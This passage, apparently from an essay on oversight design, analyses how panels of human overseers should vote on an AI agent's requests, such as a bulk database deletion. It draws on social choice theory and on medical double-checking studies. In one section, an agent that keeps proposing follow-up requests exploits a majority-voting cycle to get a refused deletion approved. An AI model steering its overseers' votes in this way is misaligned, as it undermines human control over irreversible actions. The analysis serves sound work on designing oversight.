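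People also converge without any pressure to conform. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich for numerical estimates, such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles and earned money only for accuracy. When they could see the estimates of the other eleven people in their session, their answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group's overall estimate did not become significantly more accurate.

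Other researchers disputed the broader conclusion. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) points to earlier experiments in which feedback from others improved estimates. Becker and colleagues cite several later experiments with the same result, but argue that better estimates do not necessarily lead to better votes.

Discussion can make the overseers' average estimate more accurate but lead to a worse decision. Suppose the company will accept the loss of up to 10 genuine bookings, and the deletion would destroy 15. The overseers privately estimate 1, 5 and 12, so two would approve and one would refuse. After talking, they estimate 5, 7 and 9. Their average has moved from 6 to 7, which is closer to the truth, but now all three approve. Under the veto rule, the private votes would have blocked the deletion, but after the discussion it goes ahead.

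Groups also tend to become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, which psychologists call polarisation. This can be reasonable. Stasser and Titus describe three people who each know five arguments for an option and four against. If each person knows one favourable argument that the others don't, a full exchange leaves everyone with seven for and four against, and they should be surer than before. But if three overseers only repeat points from the agent's summary, they learn nothing new and have no reason to become more confident.

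### When free discussion makes the rule matter less

The evidence most favourable to discussion comes from experiments with jars of coloured balls. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds majority and unanimity. Without discussion, the rules gave clearly different results. When participants could send each other messages before voting, the differences shrank and decisions improved under every rule. Participants mostly told the truth about their evidence, even in groups whose interests partly conflicted. Once everyone has the same evidence and wants the same result, they vote the same way, so the number of votes required no longer matters.

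This result depends on discussion being free. Puca, Saral and Sepe (2022), in *The Value of Consensus*, had groups of five identify a box from the balls they drew, and charged some groups for each second of chat. When chat was free, majority rule and a rule requiring unanimity for either answer did about equally well, and a veto rule did slightly worse. When chat was charged for, groups talked less under majority rule and the veto rule, and the differences between the rules returned. The two-sided unanimity rule then gave the best decisions, followed by majority rule and the veto rule.

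The veto rule came last partly because of how the experiment was designed. Puca and colleagues also used the voting rule to decide whether the group would talk. Under two-sided unanimity, any one member could start the chat and all five had to agree to end it. Under the veto rule, all five had to agree to start it and any one could end it. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the voting rule on the final vote. It suggests, though, that a company should let any single overseer call for a discussion, whatever quota it uses for the final vote.

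Coloured balls also make discussion unusually easy. Each participant has one obviously relevant fact, can report it in a word, and knows that the others have different facts. The average chat in Puca and colleagues' experiment lasted 16 seconds. The students who chose a president had to remember dozens of facts and recognise which ones the others lacked. Reviewing a request to delete 40,000 rows is more like choosing the president, so a panel should not expect its voting rule to stop mattering after a quick conversation.

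A sensible compromise is for overseers to vote privately, exchange facts, and then vote again. Like the straw poll in Guarnaschelli and colleagues' jury experiment, the first vote lets them share information before the decision is final. It also gives the company a record of private judgments, which it needs to detect whether overseers are copying one another. To keep discussion from pressuring an overseer into dropping a justified veto, the company can let a first-round refusal stand until she withdraws it and records which new fact changed her mind.

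### Two readers for every mammogram

Breast cancer screening has used separate judgments for decades. In many European programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram and decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, they either discuss the case until they reach a consensus or leave the decision to a third reader or a panel, which radiologists call arbitration. A recall corresponds to an overseer's refusal, because the woman doesn't get the all-clear.

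Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2018), in *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening*, analysed a year of records on 805,206 women in England.

| Who decides | Women recalled | Share of all women |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 38,295 | 4.8% |
| Either reader | 49,857 | 6.2% |
| Both readers, with arbitration | 32,863 | 4.1% |

The second row shows what the veto rule would have produced. Arbitration removed about a third of those recalls, leaving fewer than the first reader alone would have made. Only the second reader had recommended a recall for 627 (9%) of the 7,055 cancers the programme found. Double reading with arbitration therefore found cancers that the first reader had missed and also reduced unnecessary recalls.

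These figures look somewhat better than they are, partly because the 7,055 excludes any cancers that arbitration wrongly dismissed. The data also don't isolate the value of reading separately, because English screening centres differ in whether the second reader can see the first reader's decision. The extra accuracy took a lot of work, with roughly 1,300 second readings for each additional cancer found.

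A Swedish breast-screening trial shows that an organisation can do better than giving every case the same number of human reviewers. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report the trial, which included about 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard, and screening detected 73.8% of cancers. In the other group, software scored each mammogram, and most went to one radiologist, while those with the highest scores went to two. Screening in that group detected 80.5% of cancers, with no more false alarms. These radiologists also saw the software's marks on the images, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gain came from concentrating second readings on risky cases.

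*Boosting medical diagnostics by pooling independent judgments* (Kurvers and colleagues, 2016) combined more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer, made separately by over 140 doctors. As the log-odds rule would predict, the combined judgment beat the best doctor in a group when the members were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much.

The structure of double reading suits agent requests well, since two overseers can judge a request separately and a third can look at it if they disagree. The numbers transfer much less well. Screening found cancer in about nine of every thousand women in the English data, and an English reader must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year, so she sees around 44 cancers a year. She learns from biopsies whether her recalls were justified. An overseer may go a year without seeing a dangerous request, and she usually never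 finds out whether an action she refused would have done harm.

The evidence also differs. The cancers that radiologists find are visible in the images both of them see. Two overseers who read the same prompt may both lack the fact that matters, and a third reader of that prompt can't supply it. An arbiter can help with a disputed deletion only by querying the database or calling a hotel.

### Second checks of medicines

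Hospitals often require a second nurse to check a high-risk medicine before a patient receives it. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose without knowing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by saying "this is five millilitres, right?"

Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed nurses giving medication at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of the observed doses. Nurses carried out an independent check for 36 of these (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the rest. Among these 3,563 doses, those that were double-checked did not have a significantly lower error rate than those that were not. Since almost all the checks were primed, this is evidence against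 primed checking, but very little evidence either way about independent checks.

A smaller experiment found more benefit. Douglass and colleagues (2018), in *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, planted mistakes in a simulated emergency involving 43 pairs of nurses. All the pairs assigned to double-check noticed that they had the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the others. They also caught a wrong dose 33% of the time, compared with 9% for the others, though with so few pairs that difference could be due to chance. The nurses also knew they were in a simulation.

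An agent's approval prompt is a primed check by default, because it states the conclusion the overseer is supposed to verify. "Delete 40,000 duplicate rows?" is a leading question, like the nurse's. To make the check independent, the software could ask the engineer to count the duplicates with his own query and enter the result before it shows him the agent's figure. If he finds 39,200, the panel has 800 rows to investigate. This takes longer than clicking a button, so it makes sense only for actions that could do serious damage.

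### Sharing responsibility

A second overseer can make the first one less careful. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* notes that it occurs where group members share responsibility for a failure, so that nobody can single out one of them. Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, found it in a task close to oversight, where people who monitored an automated system with a partner checked it less often than people who monitored it alone.

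The drop in each overseer's catch rate has to be fairly large to cancel the benefit of a second veto. Two independent overseers who each catch 60% of harmful actions together catch 84%. If knowing about each other lowers each one's catch rate to 37%, the pair catches about 60%, the same as one attentive overseer. If their rates fall below 37%, the company would be safer with a single attentive overseer. Keeping both would also mean paying for two people's time and, if they still refuse safe actions as often as before, blocking more of those actions.

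The political scientist Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, makes a similar argument about guards at nuclear facilities. He describes three ways in which extra guards can reduce security:

- **An added guard may be a threat.** More people with access means more chances that one of them will help a thief. On an approval panel, this depends on the rule. If one approval is enough, each new overseer is another person who can release a harmful action, while under the veto rule a malicious newcomer can only block.
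- **Guards may rely on one another.** This is social loafing under another name, and it undermines the veto rule as well.
- **The organisation may take more risks because it feels safer.** The booking company might let its agent work on the live database without a backup because three people have to approve each deletion.

Sagan's argument implies that a company can't calculate the benefit of another overseer from her catch rate alone, because adding her may change how the others behave. It doesn't imply that redundancy always fails.

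*Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (Mohsen and Naumov, 2026) formally defines shared responsibility. A person is responsible for a harmful outcome if, at some point on the way to it, she could have guaranteed that no harm would occur, whatever the others did. A procedure has "peer *k*-oversight" if at least *k* people are responsible for every harmful outcome it allows. The paper's examples involve factories and AI agents, but the definition also distinguishes between the voting rules.

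Suppose three overseers vote in turn on a harmful deletion. Under the veto rule, each could have stopped it by refusing, so all three are responsible if it goes ahead, and the procedure has 3-oversight. Majority with veto power has the same property. Under majority rule, suppose the first two approve. The first could not have prevented the harm alone, because the other two could have outvoted her. The second could not have guaranteed safety either, because the third might have approved after his refusal. The third overseer's vote makes no difference, because the action already has a majority. So none of them is responsible under this definition, even if all three approved the deletion.

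Mohsen and Naumov prove that if some way of dividing the decisions among people achieves *k*-oversight, then *k* people are enough. They also give an efficient method for finding such a division. A company that wants at least two people to be able to prevent any harmful deletion therefore needs only two overseers, each with a veto.

Under the definition, an overseer who could have refused counts as responsible even if she approves every prompt without reading it. But the more people who could have stopped the harm, the less each of them may feel that stopping it is her job.

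A company can reduce this conflict by giving every overseer a veto over the deletion but dividing up the checks. The engineer confirms that the rows are duplicates, the security officer confirms that a tested backup exists, and the head of support confirms with the hotels that none of the rows is a group booking. Each signs for one named check and records how they did it, so none of them can assume that a colleague has already done their part.

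## When overseers disagree about values or about several questions at once

Suppose the three overseers have finished their checks and agree on every fact. About 40 of the 40,000 rows are genuine bookings, and nobody can tell which. The engineer and the security officer think correct invoices are worth 40 lost reservations, and the head of customer support disagrees. Error rates can't settle a dispute like this, so the company needs other standards for choosing a voting rule. Social choice theorists ask, for example, whether a rule treats people equally and gives consistent results. In their best-known theorems, they prove that some of these standards conflict.

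### Majority rule and equal treatment

May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority voting is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets four conditions:

- It gives a result, which may be a tie, for every possible combination of votes.
- It treats voters alike, so the result stays the same if two people swap votes.
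- It treats the options alike, so the result reverses if everybody reverses their vote.
- It responds to votes, so if an option is tied or ahead and one more person moves towards it, that option wins.

If voters count equally, only the totals matter. When the totals are equal, reversing every vote leaves them unchanged, so the result must stay the same when reversed, which is true only of a tie. One extra vote for either side then breaks the tie in its favor, and more votes for that side cannot undo that.

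The veto rule meets every condition except equal treatment of the options. It blocks the deletion whether one or two of the three overseers refuse. The 2-1-1 weighted rule also treats the voters unequally. Even majority rule, as approval systems use it, slightly favours blocking. If a panel of four splits evenly, May's rule gives a tie, but the software has to either release or block the action, and it blocks it. If one of three overseers approves and the others don't answer, May's rule would release the action by one vote to none, while a quota of two would not.

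The theorem shows what an organisation gives up by choosing a rule other than majority vote, but it does not show that overseers should decide by majority. An organisation with a safety default deliberately gives up equal treatment of the options, because wrong refusals are usually easier to correct than wrong approvals.

The theorem does not determine how strongly a rule should favour blocking. In a dispute about values, the quota sets how many people must find the sacrifice acceptable. Under the veto rule, the head of support's values override her colleagues' whenever she wants to block the action, but never when she wants it to proceed. This asymmetry is easier to defend when the action would cause a permanent loss than when it would end somebody else's hardship.

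### Voting on reasons or on the verdict

Approval policies often set several conditions. Suppose the company allows a deletion only if it is authorised and reversible. The security officer doubts that the backup works, and the head of support thinks the hotels' contracts forbid the deletion.

| Overseer | Authorised? | Reversible? | Delete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | yes | yes | yes |
| Security officer | yes | no | no |
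| Head of support | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each overseer's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. If the agent asks which of the two conditions it failed to meet, a majority will say, for each condition, that the agent met it.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts. For example, two of three judges may find that a contract was valid and two may find that the defendant broke it, although only one judge believes both and would hold the defendant liable.

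List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider procedures that accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all people alike, and decide every question by the same rule, using only the votes on that question. No such procedure always produces group judgments that answer every question, are consistent with one another, and include everything they imply.

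A higher quota only replaces contradictions with unanswered questions. If every answer, yes or no, requires all three overseers to agree, the panel in the example has no answer about either condition or about the deletion. An approval panel can tolerate this because an unanswered question leaves the action blocked.

A panel can still reach a decision despite the theorem. The company can count the votes on each condition and derive the verdict from the results, or it can count only the votes on the verdict. List and Pettit also suggest giving one person authority. Dividing up the checks works this way, because one overseer is responsible for each condition.

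Discussion can help too, even if it doesn't produce full agreement. Majority answers are consistent if an odd number of overseers can be arranged in a line so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end, because the majority then agrees with the middle overseer on every question.

### The errors of each method

When each condition has a right answer, voting on the conditions and voting on the verdict lead to different errors. If a majority accepts both conditions, each condition has a majority, but each can also have a majority when no majority accepts both. Approval is therefore easier to reach by voting on the conditions. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) shows that this method is at least as likely as voting on the verdict to give the right result when both conditions hold, and no more likely when either fails.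 A panel of overseers that uses it will make fewer false refusals and more false approvals.

Suppose each overseer answers each question correctly 80% of the time, independently of the other question and of her colleagues.

| Rule for three overseers | Safe actions blocked | Actions approved when one condition fails | Actions approved when both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority on each condition | 19.7% | 9.3% | 1.1% |
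| Majority on the action | 29.5% | 6.9% | 0.5% |
| Veto rule | 73.8% | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

The veto rule needs only one row, because everyone accepts both conditions exactly when everyone accepts each one. Suppose one request in a hundred fails exactly one condition and the rest are safe. Voting on the conditions is then the best of the three rules until a harmful action does about 400 times as much harm as a safe one does good. Between about 400 and 680 times, a majority vote on the action is best, and above that the veto rule is best.

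An organisation may also care whether the panel reaches the right verdict for the right reasons. Rabinowicz and Bovens find in *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions* that voting on the verdict is sometimes more reliable if only a correct verdict matters, although voting on the reasons is better in most cases. The reasons matter in practice because an agent that learns the wrong reason for a refusal will fix the wrong thing before it asks again.

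Voting on reasons becomes hard to defend when there are three conditions. List and Pettit imagine employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different condition, so all of them oppose the sacrifice, yet a majority accepts each condition. A panel that voted this way could approve deleting the 40,000 rows even though every member opposed it. A simple safeguard is to ask overseers about every condition, so that the agent knows what to fix, but to count an overseer as approving only if they accept all the conditions.

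The problem reverses when any one of several reasons is enough. Suppose the company allows a deletion if there is a tested backup or if the hotels consent. The engineer may trust only the backup, and his two colleagues only the consent. All three then approve the deletion, but neither reason convinces all of them, so letting each overseer veto each reason would block a deletion that nobody opposes.

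It is hard to say how often such conflicts arise. List calculates a 9.4% chance of a conflict among three people if each person is equally likely to give any of the four possible combinations of answers to two questions. The chance is much lower if each person's answers are correlated, for instance because someone who distrusts the agent doubts all its claims.

### Four options and a cycle

Overseers often have more choices than approving or blocking. They might modify the deletion so that it covers only rows with matching payment references, or escalate it to the chief technology officer. Suppose they rank the four options like this:

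| Overseer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | approve | modify | escalate | block |
| Security officer | modify | escalate | block | approve |
| Head of support | escalate | block | approve | modify |

The head of support likes the modified deletion least because she would have to explain two rounds of changes to the hotels. By two votes to one, the panel prefers approving to modifying, modifying to blocking, and blocking to approving. In this Condorcet cycle, every option loses to another, so majority voting alone can't identify a best one.

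The order of the votes then determines the result. In each row below, the winner of one vote faces the next option, and everyone votes honestly.

| Order | Result |
|---|---|
| Escalate against block, then modify, then approve | approve |
| Approve against escalate, then block, then modify | modify |
| Modify against approve, then block, then escalate | escalate |
| Escalate against modify, then approve, then block | block |

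The last order blocks the deletion although all three overseers would rather escalate it.

An agent that keeps asking can exploit a cycle without intending to. The panel first refuses the full deletion by two votes to one. The agent then proposes the modified version, which passes. When it asks to delete the remaining rows, the engineer and the head of support agree because both prefer a full deletion to a partial one. The panel has now approved, in two majority votes, the full deletion it first refused. To prevent this, the company can have overseers compare the combined effect of each follow-up request and the earlier ones with doing nothing.

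### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only methods of combining individual rankings that meet three requirements are dictatorships, in which the group adopts every preference of one particular person. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) summarise the requirements in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The method must turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. And the group's ranking of two options may depend only on how individuals rank those two.

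The Borda count, for example, breaks the last requirement. It gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Escalation wins with 6 points, ahead of modifying with 5, approving with 4 and blocking with 3. If the chief technology officer is away and the company removes escalation from the list, a first place earns two points and a second earns one, and the remaining options tie at 3 points each. Modifying loses its lead over approving even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

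Arrow's theorem does not apply to a plain vote between approving and blocking. Even with four options, majority voting produces a cycle only under particular rankings. If the head of support preferred the modified deletion to the full one, modifying would beat every alternative. The overseers' preferences would then fit a single scale from cautious to permissive, with each overseer liking options less the further they were from her favourite. Majority voting can't produce cycles when everybody's preferences have that shape and the number of voters is odd. Dasgupta and Maskin show in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule* that majority rule meets requirements similar to Arrow's for a wider range of preferences than essentially any other rule.

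Under the Borda count, the engineer can get a result he prefers by pretending to rank modifying first, approving second, blocking third and escalation last. Modifying then beats escalation by 6 points to 5. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that any rule that picks a single winner without using chance, and has at least three possible winners, either makes one person a dictator or sometimes rewards a false ranking.

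A yes-or-no vote under a quota avoids this problem because it has only two outcomes. An overseer who wants an action blocked can never help block it by voting to approve. Pivotal voting, where an overseer approves despite her doubts, is different because she is unsure which outcome she wants. Splitting four options into a series of yes-or-no votes doesn't avoid the problem, since the series still has four possible outcomes.

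Offering both a dissent and a veto on the ballot adds little when overseers disagree about values, because an overseer who simply wants the action stopped will always veto it.

### How vetoes remove cycles

Requiring everyone's consent for every change from the default prevents majority cycles, because each change must lead to an option that every overseer ranks higher. In the example, the default is to block, and escalation is the only option that all three prefer to it. The panel therefore escalates, whatever order the proposals come in. However, this rule often leaves the default in place. If escalation is unavailable, the deletion remains blocked, even though two of the three would accept the modified version.

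One veto holder is enough to prevent a cycle if changes also need a majority. But this gives her a great deal of power, because if the agent keeps making proposals, the panel in the example eventually settles on her favourite option. That is the full deletion if the engineer holds the veto, the modified one if the security officer does, and escalation if the head of support does. So the company has to decide who should hold the veto.

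### Who should have a veto

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) argues that social choice methods seem unable to settle whose views should count or how to measure and combine them. An organisation has to answer these questions on other grounds before applying a voting rule.

A veto could go to whoever the action would harm. Two people who gain a little can outvote one who loses a great deal, and a veto lets that person avoid ending up worse off than under the default. Here the likely victims are hotel guests, who are not on the panel, so the head of support would have to act for them. But other guests are paying double invoices, and her veto would not help them. A veto can't protect people from harm caused by delay, so this argument is strongest when the default does little harm to anyone.

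Another candidate is whoever is accountable for the result. It seems unfair to blame the security officer for a breach she had no power to prevent. But a veto would let her avoid blame by blocking other people's useful work, unless she also had to answer for blocking it.

In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), a language model played three representatives, each trying to get the best payoff for its own group. One representative made the final offer, and all three voted on it. In 12 games with conflicting interests, each played under two message conditions, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, and all 15 left at least one group worse off than no deal. Unanimity, which gave each representative a veto, passed only two offers, both of which benefited all three groups.

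Each of those games included a plan that would have benefited all three groups, but it rarely reached a vote. In a later set of 60 games under unanimity, the representative who stood to lose always asked for such a plan, but the proposer usually offered something else, and plans that benefited everyone passed in only 6 games. When the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan, such plans passed in 31. Across both conditions, the representatives approved all 37 offers that helped everyone, and the representative who stood to lose vetoed all 83 harmful ones.

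The vetoes therefore worked as intended, and the proposer's choices caused most of the missed agreements. When an agent requests approval, the agent is normally the proposer. A company could let any overseer who refuses a request attach an alternative, such as the modified deletion, which would automatically go to a vote. Ali did not test that procedure, but calculated that voting on the threatened party's request would have put a mutually beneficial plan on the ballot in all 60 games. Human overseers may bargain differently, and they rarely know everyone's payoffs.

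Vetoes do more damage when the person using one is mistaken. *Owned Edits to a Shared Decision Rule* (O'Hare, 2026) simulated organisations that share one decision rule, such as a safety standard for spacecraft parts, and hold private test records that sometimes show it to be wrong. When two of three votes were enough to change the rule, the two unaffected parties passed an edit that harmed the third. Two parties with opposite corrections also took turns getting theirs passed, so the rule kept switching back and forth.

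Requiring unanimity caused different problems. When some records were mislabelled, a mistaken party vetoed the correct fix in 32 of 200 randomly generated cases. In another test, the only compromise that all three parties accepted fell in a range where one of them had no data, and it broke as many cases as it fixed. Voting also revealed private information. One party made nine proposals, watched how another party voted, and estimated that party's private limit as 37, when the true value was 38.

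O'Hare's most useful idea for a panel is a veto that stands only if an independent test confirms the objection. This rule resolved the conflicts in the simulation, but only because the simulated test was always right. For the deletion, someone could call the hotel about the group booking that the head of support mentioned. But a call couldn't test her view that 40 lost reservations are too many, so the company would still have to decide whether that view justifies a veto.

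### Strength of feeling

A majority vote ignores how much each person cares. Suppose the overseers rate the deletion from −10 to 10, and the engineer gives it 2, the security officer 1 and the head of support −8. Two of the three favour it, but the total is −5. Adding up ratings seems fairer, but nobody can check whether one person's 8 means the same as another's. If the head of support used smaller numbers for the same feelings and said −2, the total would be 1 and the deletion would go ahead. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia) rejects simple totals because doubling one person's numbers can change the result even though that person's preferences stay the same.

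One alternative they study is the economist Hervé Moulin's proportional veto core, which lets x% of the people rule out x% of the options. With three overseers and four options, each can rule out one. The engineer rules out blocking, the security officer rules out approving and the head of support rules out modifying, which leaves escalation. At least one option always survives. With only two options, one overseer's share is too small to rule out either, but two together can rule out one, so the method becomes majority rule.

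This method is attractive because it gives everybody some protection, but it treats blocking like any other option, and an approval panel should not let an impatient engineer remove the option to block. A company could exempt blocking and use the method only to choose among the alternatives, once every overseer with a veto has agreed that the agent should do something.

### Agreeing on a policy in advance

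Many disputes about values recur, so overseers could settle them once instead of arguing over each request. In *A PAC Framework for Aggregating Agents’ Judgments*, Zhang and Conitzer (2019) propose asking several people to judge individual examples and then combining their answers into a general policy. The method of combining the answers matters here too. In one of their examples, three people each judge three cases that differ in three yes-or-no features. For deletions, the features could be whether there is a backup, whether a manager has authorised the deletion and whether it affects few rows.

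Alice's answers fit a policy of allowing anything with a backup. Bob also wants few rows, and Charlie wants authorisation. Alice's policy conflicts with the fewest individual answers. But if the company first takes the majority answer on each case and then looks for the policy that fits those answers best, four policies tie, and the company has to break the tie arbitrarily.

Zhang and Conitzer then calculate how many people and examples are enough to find the right policy. They assume that a right policy exists and that each person holds a slightly mistaken version of it, though they accept that this may be only a useful fiction. If the overseers have different values, more examples will identify the policy that best fits their answers, but won't make that policy right.

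Conitzer and colleagues extend the idea to training language models. Developers commonly ask people which of two responses they prefer, train a scoring model on the answers, and train the language model to score well. Conitzer and colleagues argue that social choice theory should guide who gives this feedback, in what form, and how developers combine it. The way feedback is combined matters because, in their example of 23 voters, three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same rankings.

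Developers already use a voting rule in this process, even if they never chose one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys results showing that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough scoring model, the standard method ranks responses by their Borda scores. If developers first replace each set of conflicting answers with the majority answer, the method follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests an option wins. For the deletion, the Borda count would choose escalation, while the Copeland rule would leave escalation and modifying tied.

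The same thing happens if the company trains an automated reviewer on its overseers' past votes. The usual methods treat disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. If the head of support has objected to every deletion that might strand guests, and her colleagues have outvoted her each time, training on the majority's answers removes her objection from the policy without anybody deciding to overrule it. Zhang and Conitzer's model records who gave each answer. A company that does the same can tell a consistent objection from an occasional mistake, then decide openly whether to make the objection a fixed limit on what the agent may do.

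## Delay and deadlock

A panel can also fail by giving no answer, or by giving the right one too late. If the head of customer support is on a flight, the request to delete the 40,000 rows waits, and guests go on receiving two invoices. People call such a panel paralysed. More exactly, paralysis is the value an organisation loses because its panel does not release safe and useful actions as soon as the agent asks. It has four sources:

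- Overseers refuse a safe action.
- They approve it, but late.
- Too few of them answer before the deadline, so the default blocks it.
- All of them answer, but the rule yields no decision, as when a panel of four splits evenly.

Missing answers and ties are forms of deadlock. It helps to count missing answers, ties and false refusals separately because they need different remedies. For example, better evidence reduces false refusals, but it doesn't help when an overseer is on a plane and can't answer.

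### Waiting for answers

Suppose the software asks all three overseers at once, all of them will approve, and each takes 20 minutes on average to answer. Suppose also that their answering times are independent and exponentially distributed, which means that an overseer who has not yet answered is as likely to do so in the next minute as in any earlier one. While three answers are outstanding, the next arrives after an average of 20/3 minutes. With two outstanding it takes 20/2 minutes, and the last takes the full 20. For a quota of *k* out of *n*, the average wait is therefore

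20 × (1/*n* + 1/(*n* − 1) + … + 1/(*n* − *k* + 1)) minutes.

The last column of the table drops the averages and supposes that each overseer is reachable in time with probability 0.9.

| Approvals needed | Average wait | Requests that take over an hour | Enough overseers answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 6.7 minutes | 0.01% | 99.9% |
| Two of three | 16.7 minutes | 0.7% | 97% |
| Three of three | 36.7 minutes | 14% | 73% |

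Under the veto rule, absence alone stops 27% of requests. If all three composite overseers answered, their vetoes would wrongly refuse 8.7% of safe actions, about a third of that rate.

The difference in delay between majority and unanimous approval grows with panel size. With nine overseers, a majority takes 14.9 minutes to answer, slightly less than with three, while all nine take 56.6 minutes and answer in time in only 39% of cases. Delays also add up when an agent has to ask repeatedly. A panel of three takes over six hours to handle ten requests in a row if all must approve, and under three hours if two are enough.

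In practice, an overseer who is asleep will not answer for hours, and three colleagues may all miss a request because they are in the same meeting. Shared absences favour the veto rule. If the three are always reachable or unreachable together, the chance that all of them answer rises from 73% to 90%, while the chance that at least two answer falls from 97% to 90%.

The cost of the wait depends on the action. Requiring the third approval adds 20 minutes on average. If delaying the deletion by a day costs the booking company $50, those 20 minutes cost about 70 cents. If the action would instead close a security hole that is losing the company $10,000 an hour, the same wait costs over $3,300.

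### The two curves of Buchanan and Tullock

In 1962 the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a general way to weigh such costs against the protection that a high quota gives. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, considers a person who has to choose a voting rule before she knows which side she will be on in later votes. She faces two kinds of cost:

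- **External costs** come from decisions that others make against her interest. They fall as the quota rises, and reach zero when every decision needs her consent.
- **Decision-making costs** are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the quota, and steeply as it approaches unanimity.

She should choose the quota at which the sum of the two is lowest.

The steep rise comes from bargaining. Under a low quota, a member who demands too much for her vote gets nothing, because the others can get the vote they need from someone else. Nobody can replace her under unanimity, so she can gain by holding out. The security officer, for instance, could withhold her approval of the deletion until the engineer agreed to spend part of his budget on her logging project.

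Buchanan and Tullock designed their scheme for conflicting interests, but it also fits errors. Suppose three overseers have the same error rates as Yan's participants, who approved 94.1% of necessary requests and 40.4% of overreaching ones. Suppose also that one request in a hundred is harmful and does 100 times as much harm as a safe action does good. The first column of figures in the next table gives the external cost of 100 requests, where one unit is the good done by one safe action. The other columns add the losses from refused safe actions and from waiting, for a non-urgent task and an urgent one. An hour's delay loses a tenth of a unit on the non-urgent task and a whole unit on the urgent one.

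| Approvals needed | Harm let through | Refusals and waiting, patient task | Total | Refusals and waiting, urgent task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of three | 78.8 | 1.2 | 80.0 | 12.1 | 90.9 |
| Two of three | 35.8 | 4.1 | 39.9 | 31.7 | 67.5 |
| Three of three | 6.6 | 21.6 | 28.2 | 66.9 | 73.5 |

The veto rule gives the lowest loss for the patient task, and majority rule gives the lowest for the urgent one. The two rules give equal losses when each hour of delay adds about 0.7 units of loss. An organisation that looks only at error rates would choose the veto rule for both tasks.

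*An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (Hoffer and Niederjohn, 2025) tested whether people choose quotas this way. Seventeen groups of five each played nine rounds, in which they first chose how many votes a decision would need and then had to agree on a point on a grid. Each member lost money for every unit of distance between that point and their own target, and the group paid a fee for each vote it collected. Participants wanted an average of 2.2 votes out of five when votes were expensive and distance was cheap, and 3.7 when the reverse was true. No group ever chose unanimity.

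In 7 of the 153 rounds, the group ran out of time or failed three votes, and nobody earned anything. In all seven, the group had chosen a quota of three or four. Groups that chose lower quotas also earned more, but this is weak evidence for low quotas on an approval panel, because the groups picked their own rules, the fees were designed to make every extra vote expensive, and no proposal could do the kind of damage a safety default is meant to prevent.

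### Blocking also harms people

The main objection to the two curves is that external costs do not fall to zero under unanimity. A veto protects an overseer from actions she opposes, but it exposes everyone else to the consequences of doing nothing. Rae (1975) argues in *The Limits of Consensual Decision* that people cannot avoid being vulnerable to the authority of others, so no rule can give everybody a right of consent. He cites the political scientists Robert Dahl and Charles Lindblom, who held that a government chooses a policy as much by not acting as by acting.

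Buchanan and Tullock partly anticipated this. They count "bargains that are never made" among the decision-making costs, so their model includes the cost of a blocked action, but not on the external-cost curve. In the next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, they describe a failure to act together as a cost in its own right. They defend unanimity only for the imaginary case in which reaching agreement costs nothing.

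Munger and Vanberg (2021), in *Contractarianism, constitutionalism, and the status quo*, discuss the related complaint that unanimity favors the status quo and whoever likes it. They call the challenge serious, but reply that critics then need a standard other than agreement for judging whether the status quo or a change to it is legitimate. Such a standard exists for many agent actions. For example, the company can count double invoices and lost reservations regardless of what its overseers agree on.

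The objection still holds for people without a vote. Hotel guests receive double invoices when a deletion is blocked, and they cannot bargain with the head of support. A company that estimates decision-making costs from its overseers' own time will leave those guests out and set the quota too high.

### Asking one overseer at a time

Under the veto rule, the software can ask the overseers in sequence and stop at the first refusal. The panel approves exactly the same actions, provided the overseers judge as they would have done separately. Sah and Stiglitz call this arrangement a hierarchy. The second overseer reads a request only if the first approves it, and the third only if both do, so if each approves with probability *p*, the expected number of readings is

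1 + *p* + *p*² + … + *p*ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − *p*ⁿ)/(1 − *p*).

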